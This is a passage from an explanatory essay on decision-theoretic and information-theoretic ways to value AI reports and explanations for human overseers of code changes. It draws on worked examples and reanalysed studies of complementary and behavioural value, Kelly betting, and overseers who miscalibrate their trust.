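The *theoretic value* is the most that anyone could gain from all the information about each case. If it is small, the decision is a poor test of explanations, because even perfect use of the code would hardly beat a fixed rule. The theoretic value can't rank explanations, since it is the same for all of them. Hullman stresses in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that it depends on the task, not on the method of explanation.

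The *complementary value* of information is what it adds to the overseer's own verdicts. Report A has a decision value of 0.52, but the overseer achieves 0.16 of that saving alone, so the report can add only 0.36. The *potential* complementary value of 0.64 also includes what the overseer could still learn from the code. Neither figure measures whether an actual overseer would use the information.

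The *behavioural value* of an explanation is the difference in average score between people who get it and people who don't, which only an experiment can measure. It depends heavily on how people combine the report with their own view. If the overseer rejects a change when either they or the AI suspects it, the loss falls from 0.64 to 0.34, so Report A has a behavioural value of 0.30. If the overseer rejects a change only when both suspect it, the value is 0.06.

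The behavioural value can be negative, when an explanation misleads people. It can also exceed the theoretic value, when people start out making poor decisions. Overseers who approve everything lose 2 per change. If they then get Report A and use it perfectly, their loss falls to 0.28, a gain of 1.72, which is more than twice what perfect information is worth to an ideal overseer. The gain is this large because they started out worse than someone who knew only the prior and the losses. Telling them the prior and the losses would have saved 1.2 without any report. Hullman and colleagues treat such a result as a sign of a badly designed task.

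If the overseer knows something that the AI's input doesn't contain, for instance that an important customer relies on a bug, the ceiling should be R(*X*, *H*) instead. Hullman and colleagues test for such knowledge by checking whether adding people's verdicts to the input improves the ideal score.

### Why an explanation can help a person but not an ideal reader

Many explanations are calculated entirely from the AI's input *X* and its prediction *Y*. Hullman and colleagues prove that such an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal reader who already has both:

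R(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = R(*X*, *Y*)

The proof uses Blackwell's theorem. The input *X* and the prediction *Y* determine the explanation *Z*, whatever the state. An ideal reader who had the input and the prediction could therefore produce the explanation without knowing whether the change was faulty, so the explanation is a garbling of what they already had. By the same argument, the prediction has no value to an ideal reader who has the input. An AI that had read server logs closed to the overseer could still tell even an ideal reader something new, because that reader would not have the logs.

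Explanations can help real readers because they fall short of the ideal one. A *misinformed* reader, in the paper's terms, has only an imprecise idea of what the input implies. The code may settle the matter, but working that out takes more effort than the overseer can spare. An explanation that is easier to interpret than the code brings this reader closer to the right probabilities. A *misoptimising* reader has the right probabilities but doesn't reliably choose the best action, perhaps for lack of time. An explanation can help this reader judge how likely the AI is to be right, and so how much weight to give its recommendation.

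In the worked case, suppose the report also names the line the AI flagged, and that looking at this line lets the overseer catch 95% of faults and wrongly reject only 10% of sound changes. The loss falls from 0.64 to 0.18, a saving of 0.46. That is more than the 0.36 the AI's bare verdict could add, because the report helps the overseer extract information from the code. The saving can't exceed 0.64, because that is the most the information in the code can be worth.

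A reader who knows neither how code relates to faults nor how often the AI is right can't use a highlighted line. Such a reader needs a direct statement, such as the probability that the AI's verdict is correct. Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark* points out the irony that many researchers don't count such statements of uncertainty as explanations.

Hullman and colleagues also dispute the claim that explanations must be *verifiable*, that is, that they help only by letting people check the AI's answer. For example, a general notice that the AI is often wrong doesn't help people check any particular answer, but it can lead them to rely more on their own knowledge.

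### The workflow for testing an explanation

Before testing an explanation, a researcher has to specify the decision and collect a set of cases in which the true state is known. Hullman's post then sets out four steps:

1. *Check the theoretic value.* Estimate how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with all the information about each case than with the prior alone. If the difference is small, choose another task.

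2. *Check the potential complementary value.* Ask people to decide without the explanation, and estimate how much an ideal decision-maker could add to their verdicts. If they already use nearly everything, an explanation has little left to improve.

3. *Run a randomised experiment.* Give the explanation to some people and not to others, and measure the difference in their scores.

4. *Compare the result with the ceilings.* A gain of 0.05 is disappointing if 0.64 was available and excellent if only 0.06 was. A large remaining gap is a reason to redesign the explanation or train people to use it.

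The third step often goes wrong, and the mistake is easy to overlook. Hullman complains that researchers show participants one scoring rule, or none, and then grade them by another. In the code case, participants told only to be "as accurate as possible" would approve any change with less than a 50% chance of a fault. Graded by the worked case's losses, which set the threshold at 9%, they would look reckless even though they had done what the researchers asked. Hullman also suggests asking participants for probabilities as well as decisions. If they give good probabilities but make bad decisions, they have learned from the explanation and the problem is how they act on it.

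The second step is probably the most useful, because it costs much less than a full experiment and can make one unnecessary.

### Two reanalysed studies and an alignment audit

To test whether the checks predict anything, Hullman and colleagues applied them to two earlier experiments by other researchers. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Some participants saw two similar reviews as examples, and others saw a heatmap highlighting the words that most influenced the AI. Another group saw a random heatmap, which highlighted ten words picked by chance.

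People's unaided verdicts captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, and the examples and heatmaps contained information that the verdicts lacked. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points with the heatmap and 8 with the examples. But it also rose by 7 points with the random heatmap, and the 95% intervals of all three overlap. Much of the gain therefore can't have come from what the heatmap showed about the AI. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more closely. A behavioural value measured against no explanation includes effects of this kind, so a sham explanation seems a better comparison.

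In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative, with one of four kinds of explanation. The explanations had almost no complementary value, and the behavioural values were tiny, between −0.02 and 0.01. Hullman and colleagues conclude that the checks would have predicted the failure in advance. This is encouraging, but they made the prediction after the results were known, and there were only two experiments.

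They then applied the framework to *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. Google DeepMind researchers and others had called for work in this field to be more "pragmatic" and to be validated on concrete tasks. Hullman agrees with the aim but thinks a "concrete task" remains ambiguous until someone specifies the states, actions, scores and information.

The task was an *alignment audit*, a search for undesirable traits in a trained model. The team trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. An auditor saw a prompt and one model's continuation, and had to say which model had written it. The explanations came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that each respond to some pattern in the text. The auditor saw descriptions of one to five of the most active features.

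The features' theoretic value rose up to three features, then levelled off at about 96% of the ceiling. The auditor's accuracy did not improve with one or two features, and rose by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points with three, four and five respectively. So the features contained nearly all the information needed, but the auditor used little of it.

However, this auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person, and there is good reason to doubt such substitutes. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, gave explanations of this general kind to people and to a language model, and asked both whether a text was AI-written. The people were right 51.3% of the time and the language model 76.4%. The audit is therefore better evidence that one can calculate the measures for interpretability than that the features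 would help a human auditor.

### What a signal adds to decisions already made

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, develop complementary value further. They measure what a signal *V* adds to the decisions *D* that a person or an AI has already made:

ACIV(*V*; *D*) = R(*D*, *V*) − R(*D*)

The estimate of agent-complementary information value (ACIV) uses two statistical models. One is trained to predict the state from the past decisions alone, and the other from the decisions and the signal together. Each prediction has a best action, and the estimate is the average difference in score between the two actions.

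ACIV is based on the idea that any information people use will show up in their decisions. It therefore counts information as complementary if people have it but don't use it. A high value may mean that the overseer never knew something or that they knew it and ignored it, and these problems need different remedies.

Complementary value can exceed decision value. Suppose a change is faulty exactly when two modules use different date formats, and each module is equally likely to use either format, independently of the other. The AI knows one module's format and the overseer knows the other's. Neither fact alone changes the probability of a fault, but together they determine whether the change is faulty. An AI's report may therefore look useless when tested alone, even though it gives the overseer the information they need.

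More often, the problem is that the report overlaps with what the overseer already knows. Amin and colleagues model the same quantity and find that, for an ideal user, a more capable AI always helps, while this overlap and the user's own expertise always reduce the gain. If an overseer's own verdicts are as accurate as Report A, the report's complementary value is 0.108 when the overseer's mistakes are independent of the AI's, and 0.12 when the two never err on the same change. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that the last case is especially valuable because, when the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, the person can find a strategy that is guaranteed to improve the expected result, even without knowing exactly how good each source of information is.

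Overlapping mistakes can also lead an overseer to underestimate risk. When an overseer and an AI that make identical mistakes both clear a change, the chance of a fault is still 2.7%. An overseer who treated the two verdicts as independent would estimate it at 0.3%.

Guo and colleagues applied their measure to existing data from a deepfake experiment, in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine, then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their answer. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value and the people's first judgements about 15%. Their revised judgements contained only about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions they had seen. The measure also showed that people made too little use of flickering faces, which the AI's predictions reflected better.

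In another demonstration, Guo and colleagues compared five AI models that predicted heart problems from chest X-rays. Each model added information to the radiologists' written reports, and vice versa. They also asked whether one model was best whatever the losses, which is a question about the Blackwell order. With two states, it is enough to compare the models on decisions with a single threshold, like the overseer's 9% line, at every possible threshold. They checked thresholds in steps of 0.01, and VisionTransformer performed best at all of them.

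Does a higher complementary value lead to better decisions by real people? Guo and colleagues looked at 34,783 predictions by 1,088 people who had AI advice on four tasks:

| Task | Complementary value of the AI's advice | Actual fall in squared error | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating art | 0.177 | 0.058 | 33% |
| Spotting sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 | 23% |
| Census questions | 0.115 | 0.014 | 12% |
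| Identifying cities | 0.092 | 0.034 | 37% |

The paper concludes that complementary value predicts the improvement. That is roughly right for the first three tasks, but the cities task had the lowest complementary value and an improvement just below the second largest. The share of complementary value that people achieved varied threefold, so complementary value is an upper limit on improvement and at best a weak predictor of it.

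### ILIV-SHAP: highlighting what the person has missed

The same team used complementary value to design a new kind of explanation. It builds on SHAP, a popular method that divides an AI's prediction among the features of its input. SHAP adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average change it makes. For *m* features, the credit of feature *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

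where the sum runs over all sets *S* of the other features, and |*S*| is the number of features in the set. In ordinary SHAP, *v*(*S*) is the prediction that the AI would make on average if only the features in *S* were known.

ILIV-SHAP keeps the formula but changes *v*. Instance-level information value (ILIV) is how much an ideal decision-maker who already knows the person's decision would gain from also knowing the AI's prediction in one particular kind of case. *v*(*S*) is that gain when the prediction is based only on the features in *S*. A feature that changes the prediction a lot therefore gets little credit if people already take it into account.

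Suppose an AI judges a code change by its size and by whether it handles dates. Its prediction would save the overseer 0.36 if based on both features, 0.10 if based on size alone and 0.30 if based on dates alone. Size gains 0.10 when added first and 0.06 when added second, so its credit is the average, 0.08. Dates gain 0.30 when added first and 0.26 when added second, so their credit is 0.28. The two credits add up to the full 0.36. The explanation would direct the overseer to the date handling, even if size had more influence on the AI's prediction.

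Guo and colleagues tested this with 421 people in the United States, who each estimated the sale prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. The researchers labelled two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that people couldn't interpret them. One AI used all six features, and another used only the four that people understood. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data, which kept the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. Their complementary values differed much more, at 4.61 and 2.00 percentage points of error.

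Participants saw no explanation, a SHAP table, or a SHAP table in which ILIV-SHAP had determined which features to highlight. Their percentage error fell by these amounts after they saw the AI's prediction:

| | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with all six features | 5.96 points | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| AI with four features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

Ordinary SHAP made no noticeable difference. With the six-feature AI, the highlights improved the result by about one point over SHAP alone, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). Highlighting in itself can't explain the improvement, because with the four-feature AI the people who saw highlights did worse than the others.

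The results support the other main hypothesis less well. Guo and colleagues expected the AI with the higher complementary value to produce better decisions, and report that it did, by 6.24 points to 5.96 across all the explanations. But the difference had a p-value of 0.555 in their own test, so it could easily be due to chance, and without an explanation the four-feature AI was slightly ahead. People seem not to have benefited from the extra information until an explanation pointed them to it. The researchers had also built the complementary information into the task by hiding two features, and they call for tests in real workplaces.

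### Training an AI to write useful explanations

Researchers have since used the measures as training targets. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to pick out findings in a text that add to an existing recommendation. They rewarded the model only for findings the text supported, based on how much those findings would improve an ideal decision-maker's result over using the recommendation alone.

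The team then asked 232 people to judge whether conversations with chatbots were toxic. Everyone saw the conversation and a recommendation based on one demographic group's ratings, and the correct answer was the majority view of all raters. People were right 49.8% of the time with no further help and 60.9% of the time with the model's findings. The direct predictions of another model had the highest theoretic value of all the aids, meaning that an ideal reader could have gained the most from them, but people who saw them were right only 48.2% of the time.

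Shu and colleagues instead trained on behavioural value. They collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 people trying to tell AI-written posts from human ones with short hints, such as a suggestion to look for evenly balanced phrases. They used these decisions to build a simulator that predicts how people respond to a given hint, then trained a language model to write hints that raise the simulator's predicted chance of a right answer.

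The reward was the logarithm of that chance. Because the starting chance is fixed for each text, maximising the reward amounts to maximising Kharkevich's measure, with a right answer as the goal. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that the logarithm weights hard cases more heavily than accuracy does, and suggest comparing it with a reward based directly on accuracy.

In a randomised experiment with 1,277 new participants, accuracy was 50.2% with the text alone and 63.8% with the trained hints. Hints trained to suit people's stated preferences brought little improvement. The best alternative hints, produced by the same procedure but with a language model's decisions in place of people's, gave 55.2% accuracy. In a second task, guessing the party of a speaker in the US Congress, the trained hints raised accuracy from 50.7% to 61.7%.

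It is less clear what the participants learned. For AI-written texts, 81.4% of the trained hints pointed to features that people associate with AI, compared with under 40% for every other method. The hints may have worked partly by indirectly telling participants which answer to give. They still had behavioural value, because the decisions improved, but an overseer who wants to be able to catch the AI's mistakes needs more than hints towards an answer.

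### Reasons for an explanation that no score includes

Readers of Hullman's blog post raised a broader objection. One argued that a radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may sensibly refuse to use an AI that gives no reasons, however accurate it is. Explanations could then be worthwhile because they persuade radiologists to use a good tool, even if they make each decision slightly worse. In principle the framework can handle this by comparing radiologists who have an AI that explains itself with radiologists who have no AI, instead of comparing two groups who both use the AI.

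Another reader gave an example that is harder to account for. An AI adviser correctly tells a student that she is likely to regret studying physics, and explains that the department treats women badly. The explanation makes her indignant, so she enrols anyway. It has made her decision worse as measured by expected regret, but she had every right to weigh that information. The reader concluded that explanations are partly a matter of respect for the people affected.

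Hullman accepted that an explanation may have value when the decision problem is misspecified, meaning that the chosen score omits something that matters. But she added that most vague research on explanations is vague for other reasons. In code review, a change might pass every test, yet an overseer might reject it because the explanation reveals that it secretly collects users' locations. If the loss table covers only faults, this rejection counts as an error, and the explanation that prompted it gets a negative value.

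## Should the value of a report be counted in bits or in losses?

A loss table that omits something important, such as the secret collection of users' locations, gives the wrong value to a report that reveals it. One way to avoid this mistake is to count bits, as Shannon and Bongard did, which requires no loss table. Decision value counts losses. Kharkevich's measure is in bits but first needs a goal, and Stratonovich's curve needs both bits and losses. The choice matters because bits and losses can rank the same two reports in opposite orders.

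### The case for bits

The number of bits in a report depends only on how common faults are and how often the AI errs. An AI company could publish this number without asking what a missed fault would do to each customer. A report on one code change might go to a reviewer, a security team and an outside auditor, and a missed fault would harm each of them differently. If they start with the same estimate of how common faults are, the report's value in bits is the same for all of them.

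Bits also add up across unrelated changes. Two reports like Report A, each on a different unrelated change, carry 0.716 bits in total. Losses add up only if the harm from one fault doesn't depend on the other, and two faults that are harmless separately might together bring down a system.

The bits from two reports on the same change can't simply be added. A second report, from an AI with Report A's error rates but independent mistakes, raises the total from 0.358 bits to only 0.526, because it partly repeats what the overseer already knows. In the earlier example of the two date formats, neither module's format alone carries any information about the fault, but together they carry 1 bit.

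Weinberger (2024) gives a modern version of the case for bits in *Towards a Theory of Pragmatic Information*. He defines the *pragmatic information* of a message as how much it shifts the receiver's probabilities. The same formula gave the earlier values of 0.816 bits for a flag and 0.197 for a clear. It counts only the probabilities of things the decision depends on, so irrelevant detail adds nothing. Weinberger's example is a slot machine with an unknown chance of paying out. If that chance is one half, each past result carries 1 bit of entropy, but the first result shifts the player's estimate by only 0.082 bits. After 49 wins in 98 plays, the next result shifts it by less than 0.0001 bits.

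For a calibrated overseer, the average pragmatic information equals the mutual information. It is larger if the overseer starts with a wrong prior that the report corrects. An overseer who believed only 2% of changes were faulty and reached the correct posteriors after reading Report A would receive 0.358 + 0.430 = 0.788 bits.

Weinberger keeps this amount separate from the *value* of a message, which he would measure in dollars or another unit that suits the receiver. One reason is that a message can change beliefs for the worse. The overseer who trusts Report A to 99.9% receives 0.83 bits of pragmatic information, although Bongard's measure gives −0.28 bits. Outcomes can also be hard to compare. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Weinberger asks what value to give a message that will probably lead to a good outcome but might lead to a terrible one. He assumes only that one can classify messages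 as useful, irrelevant or disinformative, according to whether they leave the receiver better off, no different or worse off.

### Report C

A "clear" verdict from Report A is the kind of message Weinberger asks about. The change it leads the overseer to approve is usually sound, but has a 2.7% chance of a fault. The verdict's value depends on how much damage a fault does, as a comparison with a more cautious report shows.

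In Report C, the AI flags every faulty change and 40% of the sound ones. Of a thousand changes it flags 520, of which 200 are faulty, and clears 480, all of them sound. The report carries 0.222 bits, against 0.358 for Report A. The values of the two reports, with the loss from a needless rejection still at 1, are:

| Loss from a missed fault | Value of Report A (0.358 bits) | Value of Report C (0.222 bits) |
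|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 12 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.48 |

With the original loss of 10, Report A is slightly better. With a loss of 100, Report A is worth nothing, and Report C is worth as much as before. The number of bits is the same in every row, so ranking by bits always puts Report A first.

Frankel and Kamenica's *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (2019) describes the mechanism for any choice between two actions. News has value only if it moves the reader's probability across the break-even point, and the value is then proportional to how far past that point the probability goes. With a loss of 10, the break-even point is 9%, and an all-clear from Report A takes the overseer's probability well below it. A loss of 100 lowers the break-even point to 1%, so the same all-clear leaves the probability above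 it and the overseer still rejects everything. An all-clear from Report C takes the probability to zero, which is below any break-even point.

That zero is an idealisation. If the AI missed even one fault in forty, Report C would also be worthless at a loss of 100.

Counting only the useful bits doesn't correct the ranking. At a loss of 10, the overseer would reject flagged changes anyway, so the flags are irrelevant in Weinberger's sense and only the clears are useful. The clears account for 0.146 of Report A's bits and 0.155 of Report C's, so this count ranks Report C higher, although Report A saves more. Counting this way also requires the loss table to determine which messages to leave out.

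Niu and Zhang (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information*, start from the decision instead and treat messages that lead to the same best action as equivalent. At a loss of 100, both of Report A's verdicts lead to rejection, so they count as one message and carry no information for the overseer. Niu and Zhang define value as a gain in utility and use the rate of information to work out the resources needed to send a message. This division seems sensible, but it again requires knowing the losses first.

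The Blackwell order can't settle the matter either. Report A's posteriors are 0.027 and 0.692, and Report C's are 0 and 0.385. Neither range contains the other, so neither report is at least as good as the other for every decision. Equivalently, garbling one report, by altering its verdicts at random, can't reproduce the other. Report A clears some faulty changes, so any garbled version that still clears anything will also clear some faulty changes, and Report C clears none. Keeping 90% of Report C's flags would match Report A on faulty changes but still flag at least 36% of sound ones, against Report A's 10%.

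### Logarithmic loss

Bits and losses always agree in one kind of decision. The overseer assigns a probability to each possible state instead of approving or rejecting a change, and the loss is log₂(1/*x*), where *x* is the probability assigned to the true state. This *logarithmic loss* is 1 for a probability of 50%, 2 for 25%, and infinite for zero.

The overseer does best by stating its honest belief, since any other answer adds the penalty for wrong beliefs from Bongard's formula. The expected loss is then the entropy of that belief, so the decision value equals the mutual information, which is 0.358 for Report A and 0.222 for Report C. An overseer with this task should prefer Report A.

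Counting in bits therefore means adopting a particular loss function, even if nobody writes it down. Frankel and Kamenica prove more generally that a measure of news gives its value in some decision if and only if the measure is never negative, is zero when beliefs don't change, and has an average total that doesn't depend on the order in which someone reads the news. Weinberger's formula gives the value of news in the decision with logarithmic loss. The result also weakens one argument for bits, that they add up over a series of messages, because savings in loss add up in the same way.

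Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, give a reason to prefer logarithmic loss to all other loss functions. They require that a report's benefit not rise when someone relabels the states, or merges them without losing any of the report's information about them. With three or more states, only mutual information meets this requirement, apart from the choice of unit. With two states, other measures also meet it if they treat both states alike.

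The requirement rules out caring more about one error than the other. Suppose we swapped the two states in the worked case, so that 80% of changes were faulty, and swapped Report A's error rates to match. The report would still carry 0.358 bits, but its value would fall from 0.52 to zero, because the overseer would reject every change whatever the verdict. An overseer for whom a missed fault is ten times as bad as a needless rejection has good reason to refuse the requirement.

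### Kelly's gambler

John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, had already found a case in which bits are worth money. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagines a gambler with a private wire that brings news of results, with some errors, while bets are still open. The odds are fair, meaning that a winning dollar on state *s* returns 1/P(*s*) dollars. After message *r*, the gambler stakes a fraction *a*(*s* | *r*) of all their capital on each state. The logarithm of their capital then grows at an average rate per bet of

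G = Σ P(*s*, *r*) log₂ [*a*(*s* | *r*)/P(*s*)]

The fractions have the same role as the stated probabilities under logarithmic loss, so the best choice is again the honest one, *a*(*s* | *r*) = P(*s* | *r*). With this choice, the growth rate equals the mutual information.

Suppose someone uses Report A to bet in this way on whether code changes are faulty. A winning $1 bet returns $5 on "faulty" and $1.25 on "sound". When Report A clears a change, the bettor puts 97.3% of their capital on "sound" and 2.7% on "faulty". Their capital is then multiplied by 0.973 × 1.25 = 1.22 if the change is sound and by 0.027 × 5 = 0.135 if it is faulty. The logarithms of these factors, +0.28 and −2.89, are also Bongard's values for the two cases. Over a long series of changes, the bettor's capital doubles about every 2.8 changes with Report A and every 4.5 with Report C.

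Even when the odds don't match the true probabilities, a report still adds its mutual information to the growth rate, as long as the bookmaker takes no cut. *Pragmatic Information Rates, Generalizations of the Kelly Criterion, and Financial Market Efficiency* (2009) gives the corresponding result for Weinberger's measure. *KellyBench* (2026), a betting test for AI systems, names Bill Benter and Alan Woods as gamblers who applied Kelly's method on a large scale.

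But Kelly said his result requires that the gambler can reinvest winnings and vary the amount staked on each outcome. Kelly also considers a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should bet the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return, and his gains add up instead of multiplying. On code changes at the same odds, he would make 80 cents per change with Report A and 60 cents with Report C, so his gains aren't proportional to the bits.

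An overseer who approves or rejects whole changes is further still from Kelly's conditions. A fault after a clear cuts the bettor's capital to 13.5% however much damage the fault does, whereas the overseer's loss is the damage itself. Kelly also complained that engineers had designed radar detectors to maximise the rate of information without arguing that this was the right aim: "Without further analysis such a procedure is unjustified." He thought that in general one needs to assign a loss to each kind of error, though he found that approach too broad to reveal much about communication.

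### Reports with many readers

Bits look most attractive when a report has many readers, and for two states we can work out exactly which readers they suit. Let *k* be the number of times worse a missed fault is than a needless rejection, and scale each reader's two losses so that they add up to 1. If D(*k*) is the decision value of the report for a reader with ratio *k*, then

I(*S*; *R*) = (1/ln 2) ∫ D(*k*) d(ln *k*)

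Mutual information is therefore the total value of the report to a population of readers spread evenly over the logarithm of *k*, so that as many readers have ratios between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. Report A has value for readers with ratios from 0.44 to 36, and adding up those values gives 0.358 bits.

Someone who knows nothing about the readers might accept this population as a fair guess. A company whose customers run hospital equipment would not, because nearly all of those readers may have ratios above 12, where Report C is better. The scaling also gives a reader with a million dollars at stake the same weight as a reader with one dollar at stake.

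Bits also give a complete ranking of reports for a certain group of investors. *Entropy and the value of information for investors* (Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano, 2013) studies investors who share a prior, will never risk ruin, and have no investment that looks profitable before they get any information. The paper ranks one report above another if all these investors would refuse the second at any price at which they would all refuse the first. This ranking matches the ranking by mutual information. The proof works because the investor willing to pay most for a report has logarithmic utility and so resembles Kelly's gambler.

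The ranking depends on the investor who would pay the most, so it needn't match any other investor's preferences. Suppose another investor, with logarithmic utility, has a single all-or-nothing investment that gains 5% if a code change is sound and loses 99% if it is faulty. This investor would still decline if Report A cleared the change, but would accept if Report C did. They would therefore pay for Report C but not for Report A, although Report A ranks higher. Cabrales and colleagues also prove that no ranking of this kind can hold for every prior, so readers must still agree on how common faults are.

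### What the overseer must know about the stakes

An overseer who doesn't know the losses can still use bits to compare two reports if one is a garbling of the other. The overseer can also safely ignore a report that scores zero bits, because it is useless for every decision.

For most other pairs, the overseer has to know on which side of a crossing point the stakes lie. Report A is at least as good as Report C when

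*k* × P(faulty)/P(sound) ≤ 3

When 20% of changes are faulty, the crossing point is at *k* = 12. It rises to 57 if only 5% are faulty and falls to 4.5 if 40% are. At the 20% rate, someone who is sure that a missed fault is between 2 and 8 times as bad as a needless rejection can safely choose the report with more bits. If the range is 5 to 50, that choice is no longer safe, and narrowing the range would help more than measuring the bits more precisely.

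An overseer who has chosen the better report must still decide whether to read it, which requires an estimate of the losses themselves. Report A carries 0.358 bits in both of the following cases, but it reduces losses by 0.52 per change when a missed fault causes a loss of 10, and by only 0.32 when a missed fault causes a loss of 20. If the effort of reading the report is equivalent to a loss of 0.4, it is worth reading only in the first case.

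## Should the measure assume an ideal overseer or an actual one?

Two overseers with the same losses can read the same report differently. Decision value and Stratonovich's curve assume a calibrated overseer, who knows how often the AI errs and chooses the best action given that. Bongard's measure and behavioural value depend on how the actual overseer responds to the report. The two approaches can give very different values when a report gets worse and nobody tells the overseer.

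### Report B

Suppose the AI behind Report A stops catching most faults. In Report B it flags only 30% of faulty changes, and still flags 10% of sound ones. The overseer has learned to trust Report A and reads Report B in the same way, rejecting whatever the AI flags and approving whatever it clears. For a thousand changes:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, so the overseer rejects | 60 | 80 | 140 |
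| Clear, so the overseer approves | 140 | 720 | 860 |

The overseer believes that 2.7% of the cleared changes are faulty, but the true figure is 16.3%. The 140 missed faults lose 1,400 and the 80 needless rejections lose 80, which comes to 1.48 per change. Rejecting everything unread would have lost 0.8. The measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Report A, calibrated overseer | Report B, read as if it were A |
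|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.358 bits | 0.033 bits |
| Stratonovich's ceiling at that amount | 0.63 | about 0.11 |
| Decision value | 0.52 | 0 |
| Bongard's useful information | 0.358 bits | −0.20 bits |
| Behavioural value | 0.52 | −0.68 |
| Kharkevich's measure, goal of a right decision | 2.17 bits | 1.96 bits |

Mutual information is small but positive, at 0.033 bits, because a flag still raises the true probability of a fault from 20% to 43%. Decision value is zero because even a cleared change is too risky to approve, so a calibrated overseer would reject everything. Stratonovich's ceiling is about 0.11, the saving from a different report that also supplies 0.033 bits, in which the AI clears only about 18% of sound changes and 2% of faulty ones. None of these three figures depends on what the overseer believes about the AI, so none reflects the harm.

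Bongard's measure does register this failure. The mutual information of 0.033 bits minus a penalty of 0.24 bits for wrong beliefs gives −0.20. Each kind of case has the same value as with Report A, because the overseer interprets the verdicts in the same way. But cleared faults, which score −2.89 bits each, now make up 14% of all changes instead of 2%. Behavioural value measures the same failure in losses. The two measures have the same sign here, but their signs can differ, as they did for the overseer who trusted Report A to 99.9%.

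Report B's score on Kharkevich's measure, unlike on the others, is almost as high as Report A's. The overseer is right 78% of the time, up from 20%, and the extra missed faults are weighted no more heavily than needless rejections. As with Report A, most of the score comes from the low starting point. For someone who only wanted to be right, Report B would be worth −0.04 bits.

The overseer could notice within a hundred or so code changes that the flag rate had fallen from 26% to 14%, but might draw the wrong conclusion. If the AI still had Report A's error rates, a flag rate of 14% would mean that only 5% of its changes were faulty, so an overseer who watched only the flags might decide that the AI had become a better programmer and trust it more. Checking some cleared changes by hand is safer. In a random sample of thirty cleared changes, the overseer should find about one fault under Report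 A and about five under Report B.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Report B does harm because the overseer is wrong about the AI's error rates. An overseer who knows those rates exactly can still go wrong by treating the AI's verdict as independent of their own when both are based on the same evidence. Economists call this *correlation neglect*.

In the earlier example, the overseer's own verdicts always match Report A, including its mistakes, but the overseer treats the agreement as independent confirmation. When both clear a change, this overseer puts the chance of a fault at 0.3% instead of the correct 2.7%. If a missed fault loses 10, the error is harmless because both figures are below the 9% threshold for rejecting a change. If a missed fault loses 100, the threshold drops to 1%, which lies between the two figures. Without the report, the overseer would reject everything and lose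 0.8 per change, but with it the overseer approves the cleared changes and loses 2.08.

Amin and colleagues build a general model around this mistake. They first split the effect of an AI's advice into two parts:

realised gain = complementary value − behavioural penalty

The penalty is the extra loss from using the advice badly. Amin and colleagues show that, for squared error, logarithmic loss and similar losses, the penalty is the average distance between the best decision and the actual one. With logarithmic loss, this average distance is Bongard's penalty for wrong beliefs. Report B fits the same pattern, with a value of 0 and a penalty of 0.68.

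In the main model, a person estimates a number, such as the hours that a repair will take, and the loss is the squared error. The person and the AI each average a set of noisy clues. The *overlap* λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Let τ₀ be the precision of the prior (one divided by its variance), τ_H the precision of the person's clues and τ_A that of the AI's. A person who ignores the overlap has an expected loss of

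1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the loss if the two sets of clues really were independent, and the second is the price of the overlap. Take τ₀ = τ_H = 1, so that the person alone loses 0.5, and let two thirds of the AI's clues be ones that the person already has:

| Precision of the AI | AI alone | Person who ignores the overlap | Ideal person |
|---|---|---|---|
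| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.3 | 0.435 | 0.462 | 0.427 |

This person performs slightly worse with a weak AI's help and better with an average one's, but a strong AI would do better alone. An ideal person performs better with the AI's help in every row, and always does better than the AI alone.

If the person already knows fewer than half of the AI's clues, its advice always helps. If the overlap is above one half, the advice helps only once τ_A exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). Above a second limit, which is three quarters with the precisions used here, the two together never beat the better of them alone, however able the AI is. Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving while people keep using it the same way, leaving the decision to the AI eventually becomes the better choice.

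That conclusion depends on the assumption that people don't learn. The person in the model also knows how reliable each source is, which the overseer of Report B does not. Still, Amin and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found double counting, and a study of radiologists whose diagnoses sometimes got worse when they saw an AI's predictions.

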